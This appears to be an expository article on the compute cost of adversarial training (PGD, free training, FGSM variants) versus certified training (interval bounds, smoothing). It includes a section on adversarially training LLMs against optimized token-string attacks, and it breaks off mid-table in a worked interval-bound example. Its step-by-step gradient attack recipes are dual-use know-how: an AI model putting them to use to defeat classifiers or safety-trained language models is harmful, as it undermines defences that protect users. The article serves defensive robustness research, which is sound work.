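# The cost of adversarial training compared with certified training that needs no attack loop

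## Two ways to train for the worst case

Adversarial training and certified training both aim to make a neural network robust, meaning that its answers stay correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Most of the research deals with image classifiers. Adversarial training runs an attack against the network at every training step and trains on the altered images. Certified training computes a limit on the damage any attack could do and adjusts the network to lower that limit. Some forms of certified training use no attack, and their developers cite speed as one advantage. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) calls its method "attack-free" and reports that it trains faster than adversarial training. Judging such a claim requires knowing what each kind of training minimises and what the accuracy figures reported beside the training times measure.

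### The min-max problem

Both methods address a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) revealed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

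An adversarial example for an image x with correct label y is an input x + δ that the network labels wrongly, where the perturbation δ is no larger than some radius ε. Researchers have to choose both ε and how to measure the size of δ.

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that falls as the network scores the right class further above the others. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed one thing in this recipe: an attacker may alter each image before the network sees it. The goal becomes

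$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The trainer solves the outer minimization and the attacker the inner maximization. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and can tailor a perturbation to each image with full knowledge of the weights.

If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, then almost by definition no allowed attack fools the network. Mądry and colleagues emphasize this guarantee. But it holds only for the true maximum loss over those perturbations, and nobody can compute that maximum for a deep network fast enough to train on it.

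The exact worst case is hard to compute because a perturbation can switch the network's units on and off. The most common kind of unit, the ReLU, passes a positive input through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find the lowest lead of the right class over another. When we don't know, a solver may have to go through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A hundred undecided ReLUs allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Better solvers delay splitting the problem into these cases and often avoid most of the splits, but the problem is NP-hard, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, say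 that hard instances often can't be solved with any reasonable amount of computation. Training would require solving one of these problems for every image in every epoch. A hundred epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, would require solving five million.

### Erring low and erring high

So both kinds of training replace the inner maximum with something they can compute, and the replacements miss in opposite directions.

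An attack searches within the radius and returns the worst input it found. The loss there cannot exceed the maximum, so an attack gives a lower bound. A certified method never looks for a bad input. It works out a floor under the margin, meaning the right class's score minus the best other score, that holds for every perturbation within the radius, and it computes the loss as if the network really sank to that floor. Since the loss rises as the margins fall, the result is an upper bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put the two into one inequality, which in words is

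loss at the attack's input ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss at the guaranteed floor.

For example, suppose a network has two classes and its loss on an image is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. On the clean image, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. The lowest margin an attack finds is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. But another input within the radius has a margin of −0.2, so the network misclassifies it, and the loss there is 0.80. A certified method can prove only that the margin is at least −1.5 throughout the radius, so the loss is at most 1.70. Adversarial training would minimize the loss the attack found, 0.47, while certified training would minimize the upper bound, 1.70.

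Mądry and colleagues examined how far attacks fall short of the true worst case in practice, using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps to increase the loss while staying within the radius. They took five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based searches reach similar losses, but weaker evidence that they have found the maximum, and they concede that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks often do worse against a stronger attack, or one adapted to the defence.

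Certified training has a different kind of error, which lowers the network's ordinary accuracy. To guarantee a minimum level of robustness, a certified method encloses every output the network could produce within the radius in a larger region that is easier to compute. This region includes outputs that no real input produces, so training hardens the network against attacks that do not exist. Kaulen and colleagues describe certified networks as generally far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), even the best certified networks still have a worse trade-off between robustness and accuracy than networks with only empirical robustness.

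### What "single-loop" means

Adversarial training takes extra computation because it searches for harmful perturbations. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that training on adversarial examples was impractical early on because it needed computationally intensive constrained optimisation in an inner loop. Attacks now take much less computation, but the search still runs as an inner loop within the loop that updates the weights.

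A single-loop objective has the outer loop only. It is a robustness loss that ordinary weight updates can minimise, with no search over inputs. Three families fit this description:

- Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, and trains on the worst outputs that those limits permit.
- Noise-based training prepares a network for randomized smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, in which a bigger lead for the winning class guarantees a bigger safe radius.
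- Bounded-sensitivity networks have a cap on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input (a Lipschitz constant), so no perturbation can overturn a margin larger than the cap times ε.

Optimisation theorists use "single-loop" in a different sense. *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (2020) calls an algorithm "double-loop" if it runs a second iterative procedure inside each iteration, and "single-loop" if every iteration is a closed-form update. A single-loop algorithm in this sense may still include an adversary. The survey *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) describes single-loop methods that update both players' variables, either in turn or at the same time.

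By that standard, some adversarial training is single-loop too. *Free* adversarial training, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses, replays each batch of images several times and updates the weights and the perturbation together in one backward pass. It has no separate inner loop, but it still searches for a harmful perturbation and minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In this comparison, it therefore belongs with the attack-based methods.

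Single-loop training can still take more compute than standard training. Interval bounds need two numbers for each unit, where an ordinary forward pass needs one. Zhai and colleagues estimate the safe radius during training by running the network separately on several noisy copies of each image. With ten copies, a training step takes roughly ten times the compute of a standard one, which is in the range of a multi-step attack. Whether a method saves compute by avoiding the attack therefore depends on how much computation it does instead.

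### Three accuracies

Papers in this field report up to three percentages for the same network, and a comparison that mixes them up is worthless.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images the network classifies correctly. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack, so the number means little unless the attack is named. Many papers use AutoAttack, a standard strong attack. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which the network is correct and a proof shows that no perturbation within ε changes the answer. In randomized smoothing, the proof applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, and it holds at a stated confidence level because it relies on sampling.

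For one network at one radius, the accuracies always rank in this order, from highest to lowest: clean, empirical robust, true robust, certified. Clean accuracy is highest because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. True robust accuracy is unknown, but it lies between the empirical and certified figures because a better attack might succeed where the one tried failed, and an image might be safe even when the proof fails.

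Figures from Melis and colleagues show how far apart the three can be. The networks below are for CIFAR-10, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 2/255. The hybrid network combines an attack with an interval bound and also learns from the adversarially trained network. The interval-bound figures come from an earlier benchmark that Melis and colleagues reproduce.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
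|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈0 |
| Hybrid (AD-CERT) | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| Interval bounds only | 67.49 | not given | 55.99 |

The ≈0 entry rests on a small sample. Melis and colleagues ran a verifier on the first ten test images, and it proved none of them robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Running out of time doesn't show that the network is vulnerable, but it does show how little anyone can prove about it. The network's true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere up to 72.41%, whereas the hybrid's must lie between 65.08% and 68.39%.

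The adversarially trained network is the better choice for someone who only needs resistance to known attacks, since it is ahead by four points under AutoAttack and by more than nine on clean images. It is no use to someone who has to show a guarantee. The figures 72.41 and 55.99 are not comparable in a ranking by "robust accuracy", because the first is an upper limit on one network's robustness and the second is a lower limit on another's.

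Certified methods have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report only one choice of settings. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several methods across the full trade-off and often found better configurations than the published ones. They conclude that recent progress is smaller than it appears from the papers. Even within one column, then, a gap of half a point between two certified methods may come more from the tuning than from the objective.

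### Norms and radii

Before comparing two figures, readers should also check how large a perturbation the attacker was allowed. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8/255 is eight of the 255 brightness steps.

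For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allow different sets of perturbations, and neither set contains the other, so the larger radius doesn't imply a stronger attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. The ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by 0.031, which produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 attacker's limit of 0.141. But the ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by the full 0.141, while the ℓ∞ attacker can't change any value by even a quarter of that.

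The choice of norm can reverse a ranking. For example, two linear classifiers might each decide between two classes by a weighted sum of the pixel values. According to Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the largest change a perturbation of size ε can make to such a sum is ε times the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞, and ε times the Euclidean length of the weights for ℓ2.

Suppose classifier A spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 values, with a Euclidean length of 1, and has a margin of 0.5 on some image. The ℓ2 attacker, at radius 36/255, can reduce that margin by only 0.14 and fails. The ℓ∞ attacker, at radius 8/255, can reduce it by 1.74 and succeeds. Classifier B puts a weight of 1 on a single value and has a margin of 0.1 on the same image. The ℓ∞ attacker can reduce this margin by only 0.03 and fails, while the ℓ2 attacker can again take off 0.14, which is now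 enough to succeed. If both classifiers had these margins on every test image, A would have a robust accuracy of 100% at ℓ2 36/255 and 0% at ℓ∞ 8/255, and B would have the reverse.

The families of certified training tend to use different norms. Work on interval bounds mostly uses ℓ∞. Smoothing usually uses Gaussian noise, which naturally gives certificates in ℓ2, and Zhai and colleagues report theirs in that norm. An interval-bound paper and a smoothing paper can therefore report similar percentages for the same dataset that measure robustness to different kinds of change. Zhao treats the norm and the radius as modelling assumptions, which seems right because neither norm captures what a person would call a small change to a picture.

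Within a single norm, a proof at radius 8/255 also covers 2/255, but two accuracy percentages are comparable only if they use the same radius. In the figures that Melis and colleagues reproduce, training on interval bounds alone reaches 55.99% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 and 35.28% at 8/255.

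## What the attack loop costs and how far it can be cut

Removing the attack loop can save at most the time the loop takes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) reported that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, depending on K, the number of attack steps before each weight update. Researchers have reduced this time by cutting K to one, attacking only some of the images, or computing the attack from passes through the network that training needs anyway. A method without an attack loop may therefore be faster than ten-step adversarial training but slower than one of these variants.

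### One update of PGD training

For an ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε and step size α, one update goes like this:

1. *Random start.* Draw a random change between −ε and ε for every pixel value. Together these changes are the perturbation δ.
2. *Forward pass.* Run the perturbed images through the network and compute the loss.
3. *Backward pass to the input.* Work back through the layers to find out how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value.
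4. *Sign step.* Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
5. *Projection.* Cut any change that now exceeds ε back to ε.
6. *Repetition.* Go through the forward pass, backward pass, sign step and projection K times in all.
7. *Weight update.* Run the final perturbed images forward, compute the gradient of the loss for the weights, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

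Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write one attack step as

$$\delta^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(i)},\, y)\big)\Big),$$

where Π stands for the projection.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10: a radius of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and K = 10 steps. Suppose a pixel value starts 3/255 above its original value, and the loss keeps rising as the pixel gets brighter. The first two steps raise the change to 5/255 and then 7/255. The third would raise it to 9/255, so the projection cuts it to 8/255. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves back down. Ten steps can move a pixel value by up to 20/255, which is enough to reach either end of the 16/255-wide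 permitted range from any starting point.

The attack steps have to run one after another because each gradient is taken at the point where the previous step ended. Extra processors can divide up the images in a batch, but they can't run the steps for a single image in parallel. Some single-loop methods do a comparable amount of arithmetic without this constraint. The noisy copies that MACER runs for each image, for instance, don't depend on one another, so they can go through the network at the same time if there is enough memory.

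The later steps of an attack often achieve little. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with steps of a quarter of the radius, and the network misclassified the median image after only three steps. On images where the attack fails, it often eventually cycles among the same few points on the edge of the permitted region. They stop the attack as soon as a point recurs, which saves up to 96% of the computation in robustness tests, which usually run 1,000 steps or more. Training uses far fewer steps, so there is less waste to remove, but the finding fits the experience that a small K is often enough.

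### Two ways to count

The usual estimate counts each attack step as a full training step, because both require one forward and one backward pass. Shafahi and colleagues note that the gradient for the image takes about as much computation as the gradient for the weights. If one standard training step takes T units of computation, K attack steps and a weight update take (K + 1)T.

This is a little too high, because the backward pass in standard training computes two things at each layer. Take a layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W. The forward pass computes Wa. In the backward pass, the layer receives a vector g from the layer above, which gives the sensitivity of the loss to each of this layer's outputs. Multiplying g by the transpose of W gives the sensitivity to the layer's inputs, which the next layer down needs. Multiplying each entry of g by each entry of a gives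 the gradient for W. All three products involve one multiplication per weight, so they take about the same amount of compute.

A standard training step needs all three products in every layer. An attack step needs only the forward product and the one that carries the gradient down towards the image, because the weights don't change during the attack. If each product costs one unit, then T is three units and an attack step is two. The whole update costs

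$$2K + 3 \text{ units} = \frac{2K+3}{3}\,T.$$

| Attack steps K | Usual count, K + 1 | Count without weight gradients, (2K + 3)/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 T | 1.7 T |
| 7 | 8 T | 5.7 T |
| 10 | 11 T | 7.7 T |
| 40 | 41 T | 27.7 T |

The lower count applies only if the code skips the weight gradients during the attack. Otherwise the software computes and discards them at every attack step, and the usual count applies.

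Three papers give enough timings to check both counts. Shafahi and colleagues timed training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed a small network on MNIST. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, timed a mid-sized network on three datasets. The measured column shows the time for PGD training divided by the time for standard training.

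| Source and dataset | K | Measured slowdown | (2K + 3)/3 | K + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 11 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 40 | 20.5 | 27.7 | 41 |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 11 |
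| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 11 |
| Asante and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 11 |

The usual count is too high in every case, and in the two 2026 papers even the lower count is too high. Johnson and Rim fitted a straight line to their timings and got 5.4 + 2.65K seconds per epoch. They take the 5.4 seconds to be the time for standard training, so an attack step takes about half as long as a training step, not two-thirds as long as the count implies. Much of the gap probably comes from loading the images, augmenting them and adjusting the weights, which happen once per batch however many attack steps there are. This work adds to the time for standard training but not to the time for each attack step.

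A speed-up calculated from K + 1 is likely to be smaller on a real machine. Suppose a single-loop method takes 2T per update. By the usual count it is 5.5 times as fast as ten-step PGD, and by the lower count 3.8 times. If the attack slows training by a factor of 5.8, as Asante and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the method is 2.9 times as fast.

### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that standard training already performs nearly all the computation needed for an attack step. The backward pass computes gradients down to the first layer, and one more multiplication gives the gradient with respect to the image. "Free" training uses that gradient to update the perturbation.

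On its own, this would give each image only one attack step per visit, so the method runs each batch m times in a row. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one.

Each update therefore takes about T, and the whole run takes about as long as standard training. On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for standard training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Under a 20-step attack with ten random restarts, the free-trained network had 46.33% accuracy and the PGD-trained network 45.53%. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 85.96% compared with 87.25%. Free training also made ImageNet feasible on one workstation with four graphics processors, where training a network to 40% accuracy under PGD took about two days. Earlier efforts had used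 53 and 128 processors.

Repeating each batch m times has drawbacks that don't show up in training time. With m = 8, training returns to each image an eighth as often, and repeating a batch many times hurts ordinary learning. The weights also change between attack steps, so each step uses a slightly outdated gradient. On CIFAR-10, increasing m from 2 to 8 raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 33.92% to 46.82% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.45% to 85.96%. Both were lower at m = 10 than at m = 8.

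"Adversarial Training for Free!" claims a speed-up of 7 to 30 times in its abstract and 3 to 30 times in its body. Its timings show free training to be 6.9 times faster than seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it is 6.6 times faster than seven-step PGD and 2.6 times faster than two-step PGD. By the usual count, a thirtyfold speed-up requires a baseline that takes 29 attack steps per update. These comparisons are now out of date because they measure free training against the slow methods of 2019. Free training is now itself a baseline for single-loop methods, and it is hard to beat on time per update because any method that updates the weights needs roughly T for each one.

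### One attack step

Another way to reduce computation is to set K to 1, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient at the clean image and moves every pixel value by the full radius ε. Training with FGSM takes 1.7T to 2T per update.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that networks trained with FGSM lack robustness to PGD. It also reports that a 2020 method, FGSM-RS, improved on plain FGSM by starting the attack from a random point within the radius, which needs no extra pass. But many one-step methods, including FGSM-RS, can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD suddenly collapses during training while the network still resists the one-step attack it trains on.

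A common explanation is that a single large step works only if the loss keeps rising in a roughly straight line to the edge. Suppose that, in the direction of the gradient, the loss is 0.1 at the clean image, climbs to 2.0 halfway out and drops back to 0.1 at the edge. FGSM follows the initial upward slope, jumps to the edge and ends at a loss of 0.1. PGD, with steps of a quarter of the radius, reaches the halfway point, where the loss is 2.0. Training only on FGSM's examples doesn't penalize the peak, and the network can even lower its training loss by bending the loss into this shape.

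This failure does not show up in the training loss, so anyone who uses a one-step method has to test the network against a multi-step attack during training. If the network's robustness collapses, any training that has to be repeated adds to the total compute.

The remedies that You and Lee survey differ a good deal in how much computation and memory they need. Some change only the attack's starting point. N-FGSM uses stronger random noise and leaves out the clipping, which adds no passes. FGSM-PGI starts from the perturbation saved from previous epochs, so an image gets the benefit of several steps spread over several epochs. At four bytes per value, the saved perturbations take up about 0.6 GB of memory for CIFAR-10 and about 770 GB for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at the usual resolution of 224 × 224. A later method, FGSM-UAP, avoids storing so much by keeping a small number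 of perturbations that work on many images.

Other remedies change the step size. FGSM-CKPT tries several points between the original input and the edge of the allowed perturbation, which takes extra forward passes but no extra backward passes. The ATAS paper attributes the collapse to the fixed step size, so its method adapts the step size during training.

A third group adds a penalty to the loss. FGSM-GA penalizes the network when the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy point in different directions, which discourages the kind of bend in the example above. This is one of the more computationally heavy remedies because the penalty is itself made of gradients, so the weight update has to differentiate through a backward pass. ELLE also discourages bending, but with less computation. Some hybrid methods prevent the collapse with a certified loss instead.

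You and Lee's own proposal keeps the attack and replaces the loss. If f(x) stands for the network's scores on the clean image, they minimize

$$L(f(x)) + \big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^{\top}\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac14\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2,$$

which can never be smaller than the loss at x + δ. They report that it makes existing one-step methods more robust without adding much training time. By the pass count it isn't quite free, since training on the clean scores as well takes another forward and backward pass, up to one more T.

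The "upper bound" in the title bounds the loss only at the one perturbation that the attack found, so it is not a certified bound. Another perturbation within the radius could have a much higher loss, which the formula would not reflect.

### Attacking only some of the images

A trainer can also save compute by attacking fewer images instead of weakening the attack. If only a share s of each batch is attacked, the compute for the attack falls from 2K units to 2Ks. The weight update still takes three units, and choosing which images to attack takes some compute too.

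Asante and colleagues shift, flip or partly erase each image and choose the images whose scores change most relative to the change in the image. This takes two forward passes, one for the original and one for the altered copy. With K = 10 and s = 20%, an update takes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 units, or 3T, which in theory is 61% less than the 7.7T for full PGD.

On CIFAR-100, the whole run took 15.95 minutes with the selective method and 36.63 with full PGD, a saving of 56%. The saving was 50% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but only 14% on CIFAR-10, where the times were 16.13 and 18.73 minutes. The gap between the two CIFAR results is odd, because both datasets have the same number of training images of the same size, and the network was the same, so each method should take about as long on both. The selective method does, but full PGD took about twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10,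 and standard training took two and a half times as long. Something besides the attack must have differed between the baseline runs, so the 56% figure is unreliable even though it agrees with the pass count.

The run times also suggest that the attack did not account for most of the running time. Attacking 30% of the images instead of 20% should require 22% more computation per update by the count, but it made the runs on the two CIFAR datasets only 1% and 4% longer.

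On CIFAR-100, the selective method surprisingly beat full PGD training, with 18.27% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack compared with 14.21%. But the full PGD result looks weak. Shafahi and colleagues got 22.52% in 2019 from seven-step PGD training, under a 100-step attack, although with a larger network. Attacking fewer images might conceivably still help, for instance by leaving the network more clean data to learn from. Asante and colleagues tested only with PGD, and AutoAttack could change which method scores higher.

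Ye and colleagues had earlier selected images by margin, reasoning that those near the decision boundary would benefit most. They attacked a quarter of each batch and reported "nearly" a twofold reduction in training time on CIFAR-10. But in their own timings, training time fell from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, a 22% reduction, or a speed-up of 1.3. It fell much less than the number of attacked images because the rest of the training work stayed the same.

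When Asante and colleagues ran margin-based selection, it was slower than full PGD on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it took 99.94 minutes, compared with 18.73 for full PGD. Computing a margin takes only one forward pass, so the method itself can't explain a fivefold slowdown, and the implementation is probably the cause. Asante and colleagues also found no benefit from selecting by margin on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was 31.92% with margin-based selection and 31.95% with random selection. Ye and colleagues had reported 40.25% and 30.23%, respectively.

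Informed Data Selection, another method in the comparison, attacks the whole batch before picking the images with the highest loss for the weight update. Selecting images this late doesn't reduce the time spent on the attack, and the method was slower than full PGD on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

### A penalty that needs no input gradients

All of these methods still compute gradients for the image, but Johnson and Rim's method does not. It has no attack loop, so it counts as a single-loop objective, but it belongs to none of the three certified families.

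It starts from the fact that a ReLU layer zeroes the negative entries of its input z. For any given z, multiplying by the matrix I − vvᵀ has the same effect, where v is a vector of length 1 that points along the part the ReLU removes. (The name comes from the Householder reflection, I − 2vvᵀ, which turns z into its absolute value.) For example, the ReLU turns z = (2, −1) into (2, 0), and so does I − vvᵀ with v = (0, 1).

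If every ReLU layer is rewritten in this way, the network becomes a product of matrices that can be multiplied out into a sum. One term is the network without its ReLUs, which is the same for every input. The other terms are corrections that depend on the input. There are many of them, but together they can change the output in only as many independent directions as there are ReLU layers. Johnson and Rim hypothesize that small adversarial perturbations work through these corrections.

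They tested this on MNIST by removing the part of successful perturbations that lay along the corresponding seven directions in the input. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. So these seven directions, out of 784, account for a large part of the perturbations' effect.

For each ReLU layer, the method takes the difference between the layer's output and its input and sends that difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs switched off. The result, φ, is a change in the network's scores. The loss includes a penalty if adding φ times a random number between −1 and 1 would pull the scores away from the network's own prediction. One ordinary backward pass then updates the weights.

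The method takes 12.7 seconds per epoch, equivalent to about 2.8 PGD steps on the fitted line of 5.4 + 2.65K seconds for K steps. It is 8.7 times faster than 40-step PGD, which takes 110.5 seconds, and slightly faster than three-step PGD, which takes 13.4 seconds by the same fit. Two-step PGD, at 10.6 seconds, is faster than the method, as are the one-step methods and free training.

The break-even point of three steps applies to this small network. The forward computation grows with the number of layers, because each ReLU layer adds a correction that must pass through the rest of the network. Johnson and Rim point out that the corrections could share a single sweep, but their code does not yet do this. Without that change, the break-even point would be higher for a deeper network. The published network was also the best of 25 runs from different random starting weights, each of up to 70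 epochs. If all 25 ran for the full 70 epochs, they would take nearly as long as three 40-step PGD runs of the same length.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The radius is a fraction of the image's own Euclidean length, which is about 9.2 on MNIST.

| Relative ℓ2 radius | Undefended (%) | Householder penalty (%) | 3-step PGD (%) | 40-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17 | 99.27 | 99.19 | 99.20 |
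| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.075 | 88.40 | 94.94 | 96.15 | 96.64 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

Three-step PGD is clearly better than Johnson and Rim's method where attacks do real damage, and it takes practically the same time per epoch. Johnson and Rim stress that their method matches three-step PGD up to a radius of 0.02, but at that radius even the undefended network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. The gap is wider under ℓ∞ attacks, where at a radius of 0.1 the Householder network keeps 70.05% accuracy and the three-step network keeps 86.47%. Johnson and Rim expected their method to weaken as the radius grows, because its corrections describe the network only near the clean image. They make no claims beyond MNIST.

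Johnson and Rim state that the method gives no certificate. The penalty is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It isn't the loss at any perturbed image, and it doesn't include the perturbation radius. A single-loop objective can therefore offer no more of a guarantee than PGD training, so anyone who needs one should check what the loss bounds before considering how fast it runs.

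### Compute for language models

The same count applies to language models, where researchers usually measure work in arithmetic operations instead of seconds. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the operation counts for a model with N weights and a text of D tokens (words or pieces of words). A forward pass takes about 2ND operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight and token. A full training pass takes 6ND, and a backward pass that computes gradients only for the input takes 2ND. An attack step combines a forward pass with an input-only backward pass, so it takes 4ND, two-thirds of a training pass. K attack steps plus an update take (4K + 6)ND, which is (2K + 3)/3 times a training pass, as before.

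PGD attacks an image by changing its pixel values slightly, but tokens are discrete, so PGD can't be applied to them directly. Attacks that search for replacement tokens have to try many candidates. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids this search by perturbing the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors at a layer inside the model. Both can use ordinary PGD.

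Both also train on clean text as well as attacked text, which adds another training pass. CAT usually leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called adapters. According to He and colleagues, this takes about (4K + 8)ND of computation for K attack steps. With eight steps the total is 40ND, and the attack accounts for 32ND of it. Training all the weights would raise the total only to 44ND, so adapters save less than a tenth of the computation here, although they save a lot of memory in ordinary fine-tuning.

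He and colleagues compared several methods on models adapted to classify text. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, a standard training pass over 512 tokens takes about 25 trillion operations by their count. LAT takes 167 trillion, roughly seven times as many, and R2D2, which searches over tokens, takes 3,750 trillion, or about 150 times as many. R2D2's extra computation didn't make the model more robust than LAT did in this test. When an attacker appended an optimized string of tokens to film reviews, the attack succeeded 2% of the time against LAT and 58% against R2D2, although He and colleagues think R2D2 might improve with more training.

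Their own method reduces the computation the attack needs. It runs PGD on a copy of the model that lacks a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers, then uses the resulting perturbation to train the full model. It also stops the backward pass early, because it trains only a small correction at one layer. On average, the method uses 29.6% fewer operations than LAT, but the trained model is somewhat less robust. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack succeeds 15% of the time instead of 2%. The copy can't be made much smaller. On Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, removing half of those neurons instead of a quarter raised the attack's success rate from 33% to 89%, because perturbations found on the copy no longer worked on the full model.

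He and colleagues also timed the training steps and found that the operation count predicted the time saved more accurately on some models than on others. On Pythia-1.4B, the predicted saving over LAT was 31.5% and the measured saving was 31.8%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted saving was 41%, but the measured saving was 12.7%. They attribute the shortfall to overheads such as launching operations on the graphics processor and moving data in memory, which don't shrink in proportion to the arithmetic.

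## Training on interval bounds instead of attacks

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, instead of running an attack. On most networks, these bounds are too loose to prove anything. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that a network can learn weights that make the bounds tight, and that IBP was fast enough to train larger certified networks than anyone had before.

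### Carrying a box through the network

An ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε in either direction, so the possible inputs fill a box. The box has a centre μ and a radius r, which lists how far each value can move from the centre. At the input, μ is the clean image and every entry of r is ε.

Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine, which means that they multiply their input by a matrix of weights W and add a constant vector b. The centre of the box moves to Wμ + b. Each output is a weighted sum, and it moves furthest from the centre when every input moves in the direction that the sign of its weight favours. The new centre and radius are therefore

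$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed.

For a ReLU, the two ends of the range, l = μ − r and u = μ + r, are easier to work with. The output of a ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the new ends are max(0, l) and max(0, u). Their midpoint and half the distance between them are the centre and radius for the next affine layer.

The boxes usually include values that the layer can't really take, because a box has no record of which values can occur together.

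### A worked example

In this example, a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂, and the ReLU turns these into h₁ and h₂. The margin is 2h₂ − h₁, which is 1.2 for the clean input.

| Value | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| z₁ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
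| z₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

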